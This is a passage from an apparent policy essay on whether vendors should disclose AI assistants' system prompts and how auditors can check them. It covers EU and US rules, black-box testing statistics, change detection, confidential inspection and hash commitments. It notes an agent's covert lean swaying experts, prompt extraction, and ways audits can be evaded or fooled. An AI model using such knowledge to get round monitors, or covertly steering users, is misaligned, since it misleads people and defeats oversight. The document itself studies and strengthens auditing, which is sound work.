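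In a second experiment, on decisions, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, in areas such as healthcare, disaster response and financial services. The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders match and falls as more pairs change places. In one scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user's message described the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when that description was in the system prompt. One of the six pairs swapped, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The model also switched to an imitation of Black American speech. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, five of the six, descriptions in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than descriptions in the user's message did.

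The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the measured effect, perhaps most of it, may come from this extra instruction rather than from the position of the description. A test with the same words in both places would separate the two. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

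The flaw matters less for the disclosure debate than for the paper's title. A vendor could easily write that sentence to make its assistant feel more personal, and the socialist and the nationalist would each get a slanted answer without knowing why. People may not be good at correcting for this slant. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, discusses an Anthropic study in which experts followed an AI agent's covert lean 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The task was fairly low-stakes, and people may resist more when they care about the result.

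*Position is Power* also gives a practical reason for including system prompts in audits. If an assistant that runs on several companies' instructions treats some group badly, none of those companies can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another company's, or the combination. The paper calls for transparent access so that the people affected can review prompts, and for clear procedures for acting on what they find. Asking the assistant for its prompt is no substitute for this access. For example, Microsoft suggested a sample prompt to Azure developers that instructed the model to decline such requests because its rules were "confidential and permanent".

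### Objections and replies

The July incident supports the objection that a vendor can publish one text and run another, by accident or on purpose. Because xAI was copying changes to its repository by hand, Willison suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Chan suggests that a regulator ask whether the text is current, compare it with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the assistant, and request documents on how the company prevents unauthorised edits. These measures don't prove which text is running, because that requires a different kind of access. But publishing a prompt at least gives outsiders a specific claim they can disprove, as Willison did.

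Some vendors worry more about attackers. ITPro reported warnings in 2024 that criminals could exploit Anthropic's published prompts, but concluded that publication had not significantly increased the threat. Secrecy may protect less than vendors hope, because people regularly get assistants to reveal their instructions and post them online. An attacker can start from those copies, but a ministry would hesitate to base a risk assessment on them.

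The commercial objection to disclosure is that a good meta prompt is valuable. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) described prompts as the "secret sauce" of AI assistants and said they are usually closely guarded. EU law protects a trade secret only if the information is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A meta prompt could qualify, although one that has circulated online for months may no longer count as secret. Anthropic and xAI evidently decided they could publish much of theirs and still compete.

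The commercial claim is also stronger for some lines than for others. A carefully tested instruction on how to plan a long programming task may well give a vendor an advantage. A rule about what the assistant may write about a citizen's health is unlikely to win many customers from a rival, and it is the rule a ministry would most want to read. A vendor could disclose the health rule and black out the planning instruction.

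The most serious objection is that the text doesn't predict behaviour. Its effect depends on the model, as McCauley and colleagues found, and few people would have foreseen the July posts from the wording of Grok's instructions. Someone who read Copilot's meta prompt and found its rules sensible could end up with unjustified confidence.

Although this is a good argument against disclosing only the text, it is a weak one for withholding it, because the text makes better tests possible. Researchers could measure the effect of Anthropic's published prompts on unwanted habits only because they had the prompts. An outsider who had the text of Copilot's meta prompt could attach it to the same models through a developer's account, remove one rule at a time and count what changed. The results would be approximate, since Copilot also has filters and search. Testers could also use the text to choose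 what to test. If it contained a rule about "family problems", a municipality could try fifty case files on that subject.

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules now require some companies to show their meta prompts to an authority, or at least explain why they haven't. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies behind the most advanced models.

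In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to writing a Model Report for each such model. The report must specify "how Signatories intend the model to operate", including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse, and how it should rank competing instructions. The last item on the list is "providing the system prompt".

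The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market. Signatories may redact only what national security laws require. The AI Office must keep the contents confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, so this commitment doesn't give buyers or the public a right to read the prompt. A company may submit its report through either a public link or a secure channel.

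The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the date for models already on the market. As of December 2026, the Commission can therefore enforce the rules for newer models. A provider that hasn't signed the Code can comply in another way, although Chan expects the AI Office to use the Code as its benchmark for all providers.

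It is doubtful whether all this applies to Copilot. The Code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one, and a recital says that the chapter concerns providers of models "and not AI systems". Chan nevertheless argues that a signatory has to supply the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, because the AI Office couldn't otherwise judge whether the safety measures are adequate. On this reading, OpenAI would have to submit ChatGPT's prompts. But Chan thinks the Code is unlikely to cover the prompts of other companies that build on the model, because the model's provider can't foresee those prompts. Microsoft is one of those companies when Copilot runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Copilot's meta prompt would stay out of the Model Report. On Chan's reading, Microsoft would have to submit the prompt if it followed the Code and used its own systemic-risk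 model in Copilot.

The AI Office would also be reading specifically to assess risks such as help with weapons or the loss of human control over AI. It might study every word of a meta prompt without asking whether the assistant leaves domestic violence out of a housing file.

Timing is another weakness. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reason to think their safety justification no longer holds, and in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models. They then have five business days to send the update. A vendor may not think a two-line edit is important enough to require an update, and Grok's outdated instructions were active for only 16 hours.

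### The US memorandum on federal purchases

American rules reach products like Copilot more directly, because they apply to what government agencies buy. On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent agencies memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" in government, which requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

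Agencies have to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Meta prompts appear only in a second list, for agencies that decide they need more information, as "System-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model". The memo emphasizes instructions for cases where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. The same list includes the types of output that safety filters restrict, which is close to what the Dutch assessors wanted to know.

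Two other passages apply to Copilot. One also requires agencies to request information when a model comes inside another software product. The other lets an agency ask a vendor that didn't develop the model which controls it has added, such as "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters". That fits Microsoft when Copilot runs on another company's model. A US agency therefore has an official basis for a request that SLM had to negotiate on its own.

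An agency may still not get the text. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data", such as model weights. Microsoft could argue that its meta prompt is sensitive too, although Vought's memo lists system prompts among the things an agency may request. An agency might also accept a summary instead. Any extra request should concern truthfulness or neutrality, so the memo is a poor basis for asking about self-harm or privacy.

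The order gives vendors an unusual incentive to disclose. It forbids developers from building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompted them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor with a politically slanted assistant could plausibly argue that it complies because it shows users the instruction that causes the slant. xAI could not make that argument for a line like the one in Grok's prompt in February 2025 if it had kept the prompt secret.

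The memo remains in force as of December 2026 and lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It applies to new purchases and, where practicable, to existing contracts, but not to national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May. Vendors that refuse to correct a violation can lose the contract. The material goes to the agency, and the memo does not require the agency to publish it.

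## What black-box testing can show

An agency that never sees the meta prompt can still send the assistant requests and read the answers. Anyone with a user account can do this black-box testing, and the vendor thinks outsiders need nothing more. People who want the meta prompt's wording or details of the filters think outputs alone leave out something important.

### Two assistants with the same score

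Take two assistants, A and B, and a set of harmful test requests. Without a meta prompt or a filter, both models would answer 50% of the requests. A's meta prompt cuts this to 10%, and its filter stops 80% of the harmful answers that remain. B's meta prompt only gets the figure down to 40%, but its filter stops 95% of the rest. Assume for now that the layers fail independently, so that a filter misses the same share of harmful answers whether or not the model had a meta prompt when it wrote them. The harmful-response rates are then

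A: 10% × 20% = 2%

B: 40% × 5% = 2%.

| Harmful-response rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 2% | 2% |
| Filter off | 10% | 40% |
| Meta prompt removed | 10% | 2.5% |

A tester who sees only the answers given with everything turned on can't tell A from B. More tests wouldn't help, because they measure only the product of two numbers, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

The difference between the two assistants affects users only when the filter or the model changes. If an administrator turns the filter off for a police investigator, A answers 10% of harmful requests and B answers 40%. If the vendor switches to a model that ignores its meta prompt, as some models nearly do, A's rate rises fivefold while B's hardly changes. A's customers should therefore want to know about every change of model, and B's customers about every change to the filter, but neither group can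 learn this from the 2% score the assistants share. Replacing A's filter with B's would cut A's rate to 0.5%, but nobody could work out from the score that the filter is the part to replace.

In practice, the same odd request may defeat both layers, so their failures probably overlap. Suppose a tester sends A 100 harmful requests. Without the meta prompt, the model answers 50 and the filter misses 10 of those answers. With the meta prompt, the model still answers 10. If these are exactly the 10 that the filter misses, all of them reach the user and the filter contributes nothing. If there is no overlap, none of them do. Separate tests of A's two layers are therefore compatible with any overall rate from 0% to 10%. For B the range is only 0% to 2.5%, because its filter misses so little in the first place. (Both ranges assume that the meta prompt only prevents harmful answers and never changes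 their wording, which is generous.)

This supports the vendor's argument that somebody has to test the layers together. But the separate figures become more useful when the failures overlap. If A's measured rate were 6%, a reader who also had the 10% figure could calculate that the filter stopped only 40% of what got past the meta prompt, half its rate for harmful answers in general. That would suggest that the two layers share a weakness. A reader who had only the 6% figure would conclude only that A was somewhat unsafe.

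### How many tests it takes

Even the overall failure rate takes more tests to estimate than people tend to expect. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 tests, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

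The bound also applies only to the set of requests the tester sampled from. A test of three hundred English questions about weapons doesn't measure how the assistant responds to Dutch questions about self-harm, or how it behaves on the fiftieth turn of a conversation. Testers can widen the set by rewriting requests. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) does this with misspellings, role-play and translations into Chinese and French. For each model and type of rewriting, it tests whether the model complies with fewer than 40% of the requests, and it calculates beforehand how many samples it needs for a 95% chance of confirming this.

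Rewording a question adds less evidence than asking a new one, because versions of the same question tend to pass or fail together. If 300 tests consist of 30 questions in ten versions each, and the results within each question have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 55 independent tests. If all 300 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5% instead of 1%.

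Comparing two versions takes even more tests. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% one takes about 1,140 tests of each version, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. An auditor who ran 300 tests before an update and 300 after it would expect about 6 failures and then 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So even a fairly diligent auditor could miss an update that doubled the rate of harmful answers.

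Large differences, by contrast, take few tests to find. With their filters off, A and B have rates of 10% and 40%, and about 30 tests of each would normally be enough to tell them apart. A tester who can turn the filters off can learn more than one who runs any number of extra tests with everything on.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful turns a true rate of 2% into a reported rate of about 3%. A tester also needs a separate set of acceptable requests to measure over-refusal, and the number of tests limits what those results can show in the same way.

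### Signs of which layer acted

Testers sometimes see more than the final answer, most obviously an error code. When a developer's program calls a model through an API, a blocked request may return a content filter code instead of an answer. But an assistant such as Copilot can turn that code into a polite sentence before the user sees it. A meta prompt can also prescribe a polite refusal, as the one for the Contoso shop does, and the two messages may read exactly alike.

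An answer that appears on the screen and then vanishes is better evidence. The model must have written it, so neither its training nor the meta prompt prevented it, and a later check must have removed it. In the example, a tester could distinguish A from B without changing any settings, because A would withdraw 8 answers per 100 harmful requests and B would withdraw 38. This works only if the vendor displays text while the model is still writing. If the vendor holds the answer back until the filter has checked it, the tester sees no withdrawals to count. Filters also withdraw harmless answers by mistake, so the tester has to read the text before it disappears.

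Switching an administrator setting on and off, such as Copilot's harmful content protection, comes closest to a proper ablation, though the switch may change more than the filter.

A tester can also try the same model without the product's meta prompt, by renting it through a developer account. If the bare model answers half of the harmful requests and the product answers 2%, the vendor's additions appear to make a large difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the meta prompt from that of the filter, though, and the rented model may be a different version from the one in the product. The rented model may also come with additions of its own. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked 75 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. It found that the input at 44% of them differed from the format the model's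 developer specifies, and that some providers had added hidden system prompts.

Wang and colleagues detected hidden text by counting tokens. Providers usually report how many input tokens they processed, and an auditor who knows the model's vocabulary can count the tokens in the original message. If the provider's figure is consistently higher, somebody has added text. Five of the nine endpoints they examined closely had a surplus, ranging from about one token to 25. The surplus shows the length of the hidden text but not its meaning. Chat products also don't usually show users a token count.

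The vendor controls all of these signs and could remove any of them in an ordinary redesign, so an auditor who can use them this year may not be able to next year. Outsiders have also recovered the hidden prompts of commercial systems. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with success rates above 80%. However, outsiders can't be sure that a recovered prompt is complete or still in use.

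### Checking a prompt against a known text

An auditor who already has a candidate text can ask the narrower question of whether the assistant is running it. Levin and colleagues designed a test for this in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) to detect the use of stolen prompts. Kröger and Barkett explain how the test works in *Don't Change My View* (2025) and use it for another purpose.

The auditor asks the suspect assistant and a reference copy with the known prompt the same set of questions, several times each. A small language model converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings for each side and calculates how similar the two averages are. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers to each question, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates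 the similarity each time. If the real groups are less alike than at least 95% of the random pairs, the prompts are probably different. Otherwise, the test hasn't detected a difference, though one may still exist.

Kröger and Barkett compared an assistant's answers with its earlier ones to detect whether somebody had given it an ideological slant. They began with short prompts, sometimes adding a religious identity. The test was right in 95% of 100 comparisons for GPT-4o and 98% for Claude Sonnet 4. They then told models to let belief in a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it, and asked only general political questions. The test was 98% to 100% accurate here. It also got all 50 comparisons right when they used the long prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4 and a version they had slanted towards conservative Christianity.

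These results are impressive for a method that needs so few resources, but the experiments held the model fixed. In a real product, a new model would trigger the same alarm as a new prompt. So would trivial edits to the prompt, since Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors can produce a detectable shift. Running the test daily with a 5% risk of a false alarm would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

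How clearly a prompt shows in a model's answers depends on the question. Chen and colleagues collected 288,000 answers from four families of models and found that the choice of prompt explained an average of 24.4% of the variation in the answers. It explained 42.9% for school mathematics problems, which models solve in visibly different styles, but only 1.7% for exam questions with fixed answers. An auditor should therefore ask open questions, as Kröger and Barkett did.

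Chen and colleagues also tested how well an outsider could recognise a reworded copy of a prompt. They measured the chance that a true copy scores higher than an unrelated prompt from the same field, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.876 when both assistants ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. On one task with very short answers, adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the result from 0.978 to 0.547, so a vendor could disguise its prompt quite easily.

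An auditor with several candidate prompts can test which one best explains the assistant's answers. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tries this with six possibilities, including no prompt, a secret intention to cause harm, and an openly stated love of trains. A model calculates how probable the observed answers would be under each one, and the possibility with the highest total is selected. When the model that wrote the answers did the calculation with the real prompts, it identified every hidden intention from ten answers. A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, was right 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with thirty, compared with 17% by chance. GPT-4.1, asked to classify the answers, did no better than chance.

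The researchers had to leave out one natural candidate, a prompt describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model scored it as the most likely explanation for almost anything an assistant writes. Many vendors' meta prompts presumably describe this kind of assistant, so the method may be weakest on ordinary safety instructions and strongest on odd or malicious ones.

### Detecting silent changes

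Users of an assistant would often settle for knowing that something has changed, even if they can't find out what. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two sets of answers, P and Q. They count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token, and calculate

D = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q.

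If P and Q come from the same model with the same settings, D should be close to zero. Using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting distortions such as weights stored at lower precision or hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, at less than a dollar per audit. Microsoft's Azure passed every test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses the test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful service, because it covers only the samples tested.

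Later methods are far cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in return, along with the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each of the leading candidates for that token. These values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for jumps far outside the normal range. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year.

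The researchers identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The method doesn't reveal whether a provider edited a prompt, retrained the model or just moved it to different hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

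*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so an input that used to produce either token now always produces the same one. The researchers found these inputs by setting the randomness to zero, trying each candidate three times, and keeping those that gave more than one answer. They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

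In both papers' controlled experiments, the researchers changed the models' weights and kept the prompts the same. Editing a meta prompt should also change the probabilities, but the direct evidence that such edits are detectable comes from Kröger and Barkett.

Combining two tests may help to distinguish a new prompt from a new model. Wang and colleagues kept five small models fixed and changed only the system message. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and for three of the five models a single blank space was enough to cause this error. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which compares an endpoint with an authentic copy of the model, was wrong in 8 of the 15. Wang and colleagues' own method was wrong in one. It gives the model several equivalent tools for a task, such as three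 different calendars, and records which one the model picks, a choice that depends much more on training than on the prompt.

Someone auditing the prompt can use the prompt-caused alarms that a model auditor would treat as errors. If a text-based test detects a change and the tool-choice test doesn't, an edited prompt is a plausible explanation. The results from real endpoints only partly fit this pattern. The text-based test flagged all five endpoints with surplus tokens, while the tool-choice test flagged only the one with the longest addition. But two endpoints without surplus tokens also failed the text-based test and passed the tool-choice test. The hidden texts were also tiny, whereas a commercial meta prompt may contain pages of instructions about tools, which could easily change the choices that the method relies on.

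| Method | What the auditor must already hold | What an alarm or match means |
|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues | The candidate prompt and the same model to run it on | An alarm means the prompts probably differ |
| Kröger and Barkett | Earlier answers to the same questions | The prompt, the model or something else has changed |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers produced by the known prompt and by an unrelated one | The assistant probably uses a copy |
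| *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions* | A list of candidate prompts and a model that can score answers | One candidate fits better than the others |
| Gao and colleagues | The model's published weights, or earlier answers | The two sets of answers come from different systems |
| Zhu and colleagues | An authentic copy of the model, running locally | The endpoint behaves differently from the copy |
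| Chauvin and colleagues (log probabilities) | Earlier log probabilities from the same endpoint | Something has changed, possibly only the hardware |
| Chauvin and colleagues (tied tokens) | Earlier samples and control over randomness | Something has changed |
| Wang and colleagues | A trusted reference and control over the tools on offer | The model has probably changed |

An ordinary Copilot user can't meet most of these requirements, because they can't set the randomness, choose the tools or run a second copy. Kröger and Barkett's version needs only saved answers, so a ministry could start using it immediately. The ministry would probably get more false alarms than they did, because Copilot chooses among several models and adds search results that change from day to day.

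All of these methods could also miss a change to the content filter. If Microsoft made a filter stricter, the answers to the letter "x" and to general questions about politics would stay the same, because the filter never blocked them. To catch such a change, a ministry could keep a set of borderline requests that Copilot blocks about half the time and count the blocks each week. The ministry could use an alarm from either kind of monitoring to decide when to repeat the larger and more expensive safety tests, though the alarm wouldn't show that Copilot had become less safe.

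### Whether outcomes are enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare black-box auditing to judging software without reading or modifying its code. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the result. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Testers can't study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. When they find a failure, they can offer little advice on repairing it.

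Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's weights and internal calculations, while outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results. White-box access is the more ambitious demand, but it would help less in assessing a meta prompt, which isn't stored in the weights. Outside-the-box access could include the prompt's text and the results of the developer's ablations, and those results alone would be enough to tell A from B.

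The opposing view is that outcomes are what matter. While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google also had an interest in keeping its code private.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that evidence from black-box tests can be attributed definitively to the system, while other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. If Copilot gives a harmful answer, that is evidence of how Copilot behaves, whatever its meta prompt contains. The same tests work for different vendors' products and keep working after a vendor replaces the model. They are relatively inexpensive to repeat and don't expose trade secrets.

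But Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and accept that it isn't always sufficient. It can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence that a legal claim needs. Their position is therefore closer to Casper and colleagues' than the titles suggest. The two-system example contradicts Google's claim that testing outputs is always better than looking inside, but not Cen and Alur's position.

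Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit like a legal case, in which one side has the burden of proof. Suppose the standard is a harmful-response rate of 1% and an auditor runs 300 tests. If the vendor has to prove that its rate is below 1%, it fails with a single harmful response. If the auditor has to prove that the rate is above 1%, the auditor needs at least 7. With 1 to 6, neither side can prove its claim, so whether the vendor passes depends on who has the burden of proof. The Dutch assessors in effect put the burden on Microsoft when they kept a risk at medium because they couldn't yet verify the measures against it.

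Black-box tests could also have advanced the Dutch dispute over sensitive subjects. A municipality could invent 100 requests for emergency housing because of violence at home, make a copy of each that changes only the cause to a fire, and ask Copilot to summarise all 200. If the summaries left out the reason for the urgency in 20 of the files about violence and 2 of the files about fire, the municipality would have good grounds to stop using Copilot for such cases, whatever caused the omissions. It would still need Microsoft's help to find out whether the meta prompt, a filter or the model's training was responsible.

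## What confidential inspection and attestation can verify

Microsoft could keep the meta prompt confidential and still tell a municipality which component had left the violence out of its summaries. Financial auditors similarly read confidential ledgers and publish only a conclusion. How well this works for a meta prompt depends on what the vendor lets the auditor do. The vendor's cooperation can range from answering a letter to running the assistant on hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded.

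### Written answers

The vendor discloses least when it answers questions in writing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers, lists signed statements by management, called written representations, among the evidence an auditor can use. Only the weakest kind of audit it proposes relies heavily on them.

A buyer learns more by asking the vendor questions whose written answers a later inspection could prove wrong. For example, the buyer could ask when the meta prompt last changed, whether every model behind the assistant receives the same text, whether the software repeats the safety rules later in a conversation, and whether any line mentions domestic violence or sexual orientation. The Dutch assessors would have learned more from a signed "no" to the last question than they did from Microsoft's promise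 to investigate options.

A signed answer shows that someone at the company was willing to vouch for it, and a false one can have consequences under a contract. The answer could still be an honest mistake. If a customer had asked xAI on the morning of 8 July 2025 whether Grok was still running its old instructions, the company might have answered no in good faith. Providing a signed answer takes the vendor a few days of staff time and exposes it to some legal risk.

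### Reading the prompt and its history

An auditor who reads the meta prompt under a confidentiality agreement does not have to rely on the vendor's description of it. The auditor can check whether it contains a rule about family problems, how broad that rule is and whether it has exceptions, and can also find instructions nobody thought to ask about, such as one that protects the vendor from criticism. The published finding might be a single sentence stating that the meta prompt contains no instruction to leave out lawful subjects when summarising a file.

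The vendor's main worry is a leak, and a few pages of prose are easy to memorise. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where a small team examines confidential documents in isolation and takes no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. They also suggest monitored devices, work on the vendor's premises and professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle what they see. A meta prompt is a far smaller secret than a model's weights, so a reading room with no phones would probably be enough.

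Confidentiality also puts the customer at a disadvantage. The auditor can't quote the line that justifies the conclusion, so the customer has to trust the auditor's judgment, and in most such arrangements the vendor pays the auditor's fee. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

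An auditor who reads only the current text also can't tell what last month's version contained. That requires the change history, where software teams normally record every edit, its author, its date and who approved it. With the history, the auditor can see whether the vendor weakened a safety rule soon after an assessment, or hurriedly added one after bad press and never tested it. Sharing the history is riskier for the vendor than sharing the current text, because the history may document its mistakes.

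Outsiders can help check whether a vendor's change history is complete. Suppose a ministry has saved Copilot's answers to the same questions every week, and the answers shifted sharply in early March. If the records of the meta prompt, the filters, the search system and the models all show no edit around that date, something is probably missing from them. The auditor can also send requests from an ordinary account and ask to see the complete input the vendor's software assembled for each one. This exposes no other customer's data, and it would have caught Grok's outdated instructions while they were live. A vendor set on deceiving the auditor could still forge the log.

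### An ablation in four conditions

None of this measures the meta prompt's effect. To measure it, the auditor has to run the assistant with and without the meta prompt, on the vendor's machines and under the vendor's supervision. With the filter as a second layer, there are four conditions to test: both on, only the meta prompt on, only the filter on, and both off.

The auditor would choose perhaps 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 acceptable ones, and keep them secret until the day of the test. The harmful set should include requests for dangerous information, attempts to get round the rules, and emails with planted instructions. The acceptable set should include requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, along with ordinary work, such as summarising a housing file that mentions violence. Every request goes through every condition with the same model version and the same search results,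 so that only the layers differ. That makes 8,000 answers for each model the assistant uses, and more if the auditor repeats requests to average out the randomness. The answers should be graded, by people or programs, without any indication of which condition produced them, and with a separate category for answers that look helpful but leave out something important.

Besides its safety lines, the meta prompt usually explains how to use the search function, so deleting all of it would break the product and muddle the results. It would be better to replace only the safety lines with neutral text of the same length, so that the presence of extra text can't explain a difference.

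The auditor should also send some of the same requests to the public product from ordinary accounts. If the results differ noticeably from the condition with both layers on, the vendor's test setup doesn't match the product people use.

The results might look like this. All the figures are invented, and those for harmful answers are taken from the vendor's case for whole-system testing.

| Condition | Harmful answers reaching the user, per 1,000 harmful requests | Refusals, per 1,000 acceptable requests |
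|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 20 | 85 |
| Meta prompt only | 40 | 60 |
| Filter only | 30 | 45 |
| Neither | 200 | 15 |

The second row applies to a police force that plans to switch off the filter, because its investigators would see twice as many harmful answers as other users. The third is relevant to a ministry that hears the vendor is moving to a new model. If the new model ignored the meta prompt but otherwise behaved like the old one, harmful answers would rise from 20 to 30, which is bad but not catastrophic. The bottom row shows how much the model's own training achieves, and therefore what the buyer could expect if both layers failed at once.

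The refusal figures may be the most useful part for a buyer. With the filter on, adding the meta prompt's safety lines prevents 10 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and causes 40 more refusals per 1,000 acceptable requests. A school might gladly accept that tradeoff. A social services department, whose staff write about abuse every day, could reasonably ask the vendor to loosen the prompt and rely more on the filter.

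Sending the same requests through every condition also makes small differences easier to trust. Suppose 30 requests get past the filter alone and 20 get past both layers, all of them among the original 30. Adding the meta prompt then stopped ten harmful answers and let no new ones through. If the meta prompt had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur in only about one test in 500. If each condition used a fresh set of requests, a result of 30 against 20 could easily be due to chance.

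The computing cost is minor, but the vendor has to build a version of the product with removable protections, keep the harmful answers from leaking, and accept that somebody will know the figure in the bottom row. That figure could easily lead to a headline such as "Copilot answers one in five harmful requests without its safeguards", which would be unfair because nobody can use the product that way. To reduce that risk, the vendor and the auditor could agree in advance to publish all four rows or none.

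The findings hold only for the versions tested, so customers need a way to find out if the vendor later rewrites the meta prompt.

### Committing to a text without showing it

A vendor can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that a text hasn't changed, without revealing it now. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma gives a completely different string.

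1. The vendor takes the exact template of its meta prompt, t, and generates a long random number, r, called the salt.
2. It joins the two and computes the hash c = H(r ‖ t), where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "followed by".
3. It publishes c with the date and keeps r and t secret.
4. Later, it shows r and t to the auditor, who computes the hash again and compares the result with the published c.

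If the two hashes match, the auditor is reading the text the vendor committed to on that date. The hash function needs two properties for this. It must not be feasible to find two inputs with the same hash, so that the vendor can't swap in a more presentable text afterwards, or to work backwards from a hash to its input. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) requires both properties for a more ambitious scheme.

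The salt protects against guessing. Without it, anyone could hash a leaked copy of the meta prompt and learn whether it was exactly right. An attacker who had last month's text could also try likely edits until one matched. With a salt of 256 random bits, the attacker would also have to guess the salt, which is computationally infeasible.

A vendor could cheat by publishing commitments to five different texts and later showing only the best one. To prevent this, the vendor can publish a single numbered series in which each new hash also covers the previous one:

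cₖ = H(rₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ cₖ₋₁).

An auditor who opens the whole series can then confirm that no version is missing from it.

Such a series would cost the vendor almost nothing, and customers would benefit even if no auditor ever opened it. A ministry that saw a new hash would know that the meta prompt had changed and could rerun its tests. Copilot's customers can't currently learn of such changes from their logs. An auditor could also attach a finding to a hash, so that everybody would see when the finding no longer applied. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse in this way when the facts behind them change. The signal is crude, because fixing a typo changes the hash just as removing the rule on self-harm does.

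The commitment proves that the text is unchanged, but not that it is in use. If xAI had published a hash of every prompt in its repository in July 2025, every hash would have matched while Grok ran on the outdated instructions.

### Attesting to the text in use

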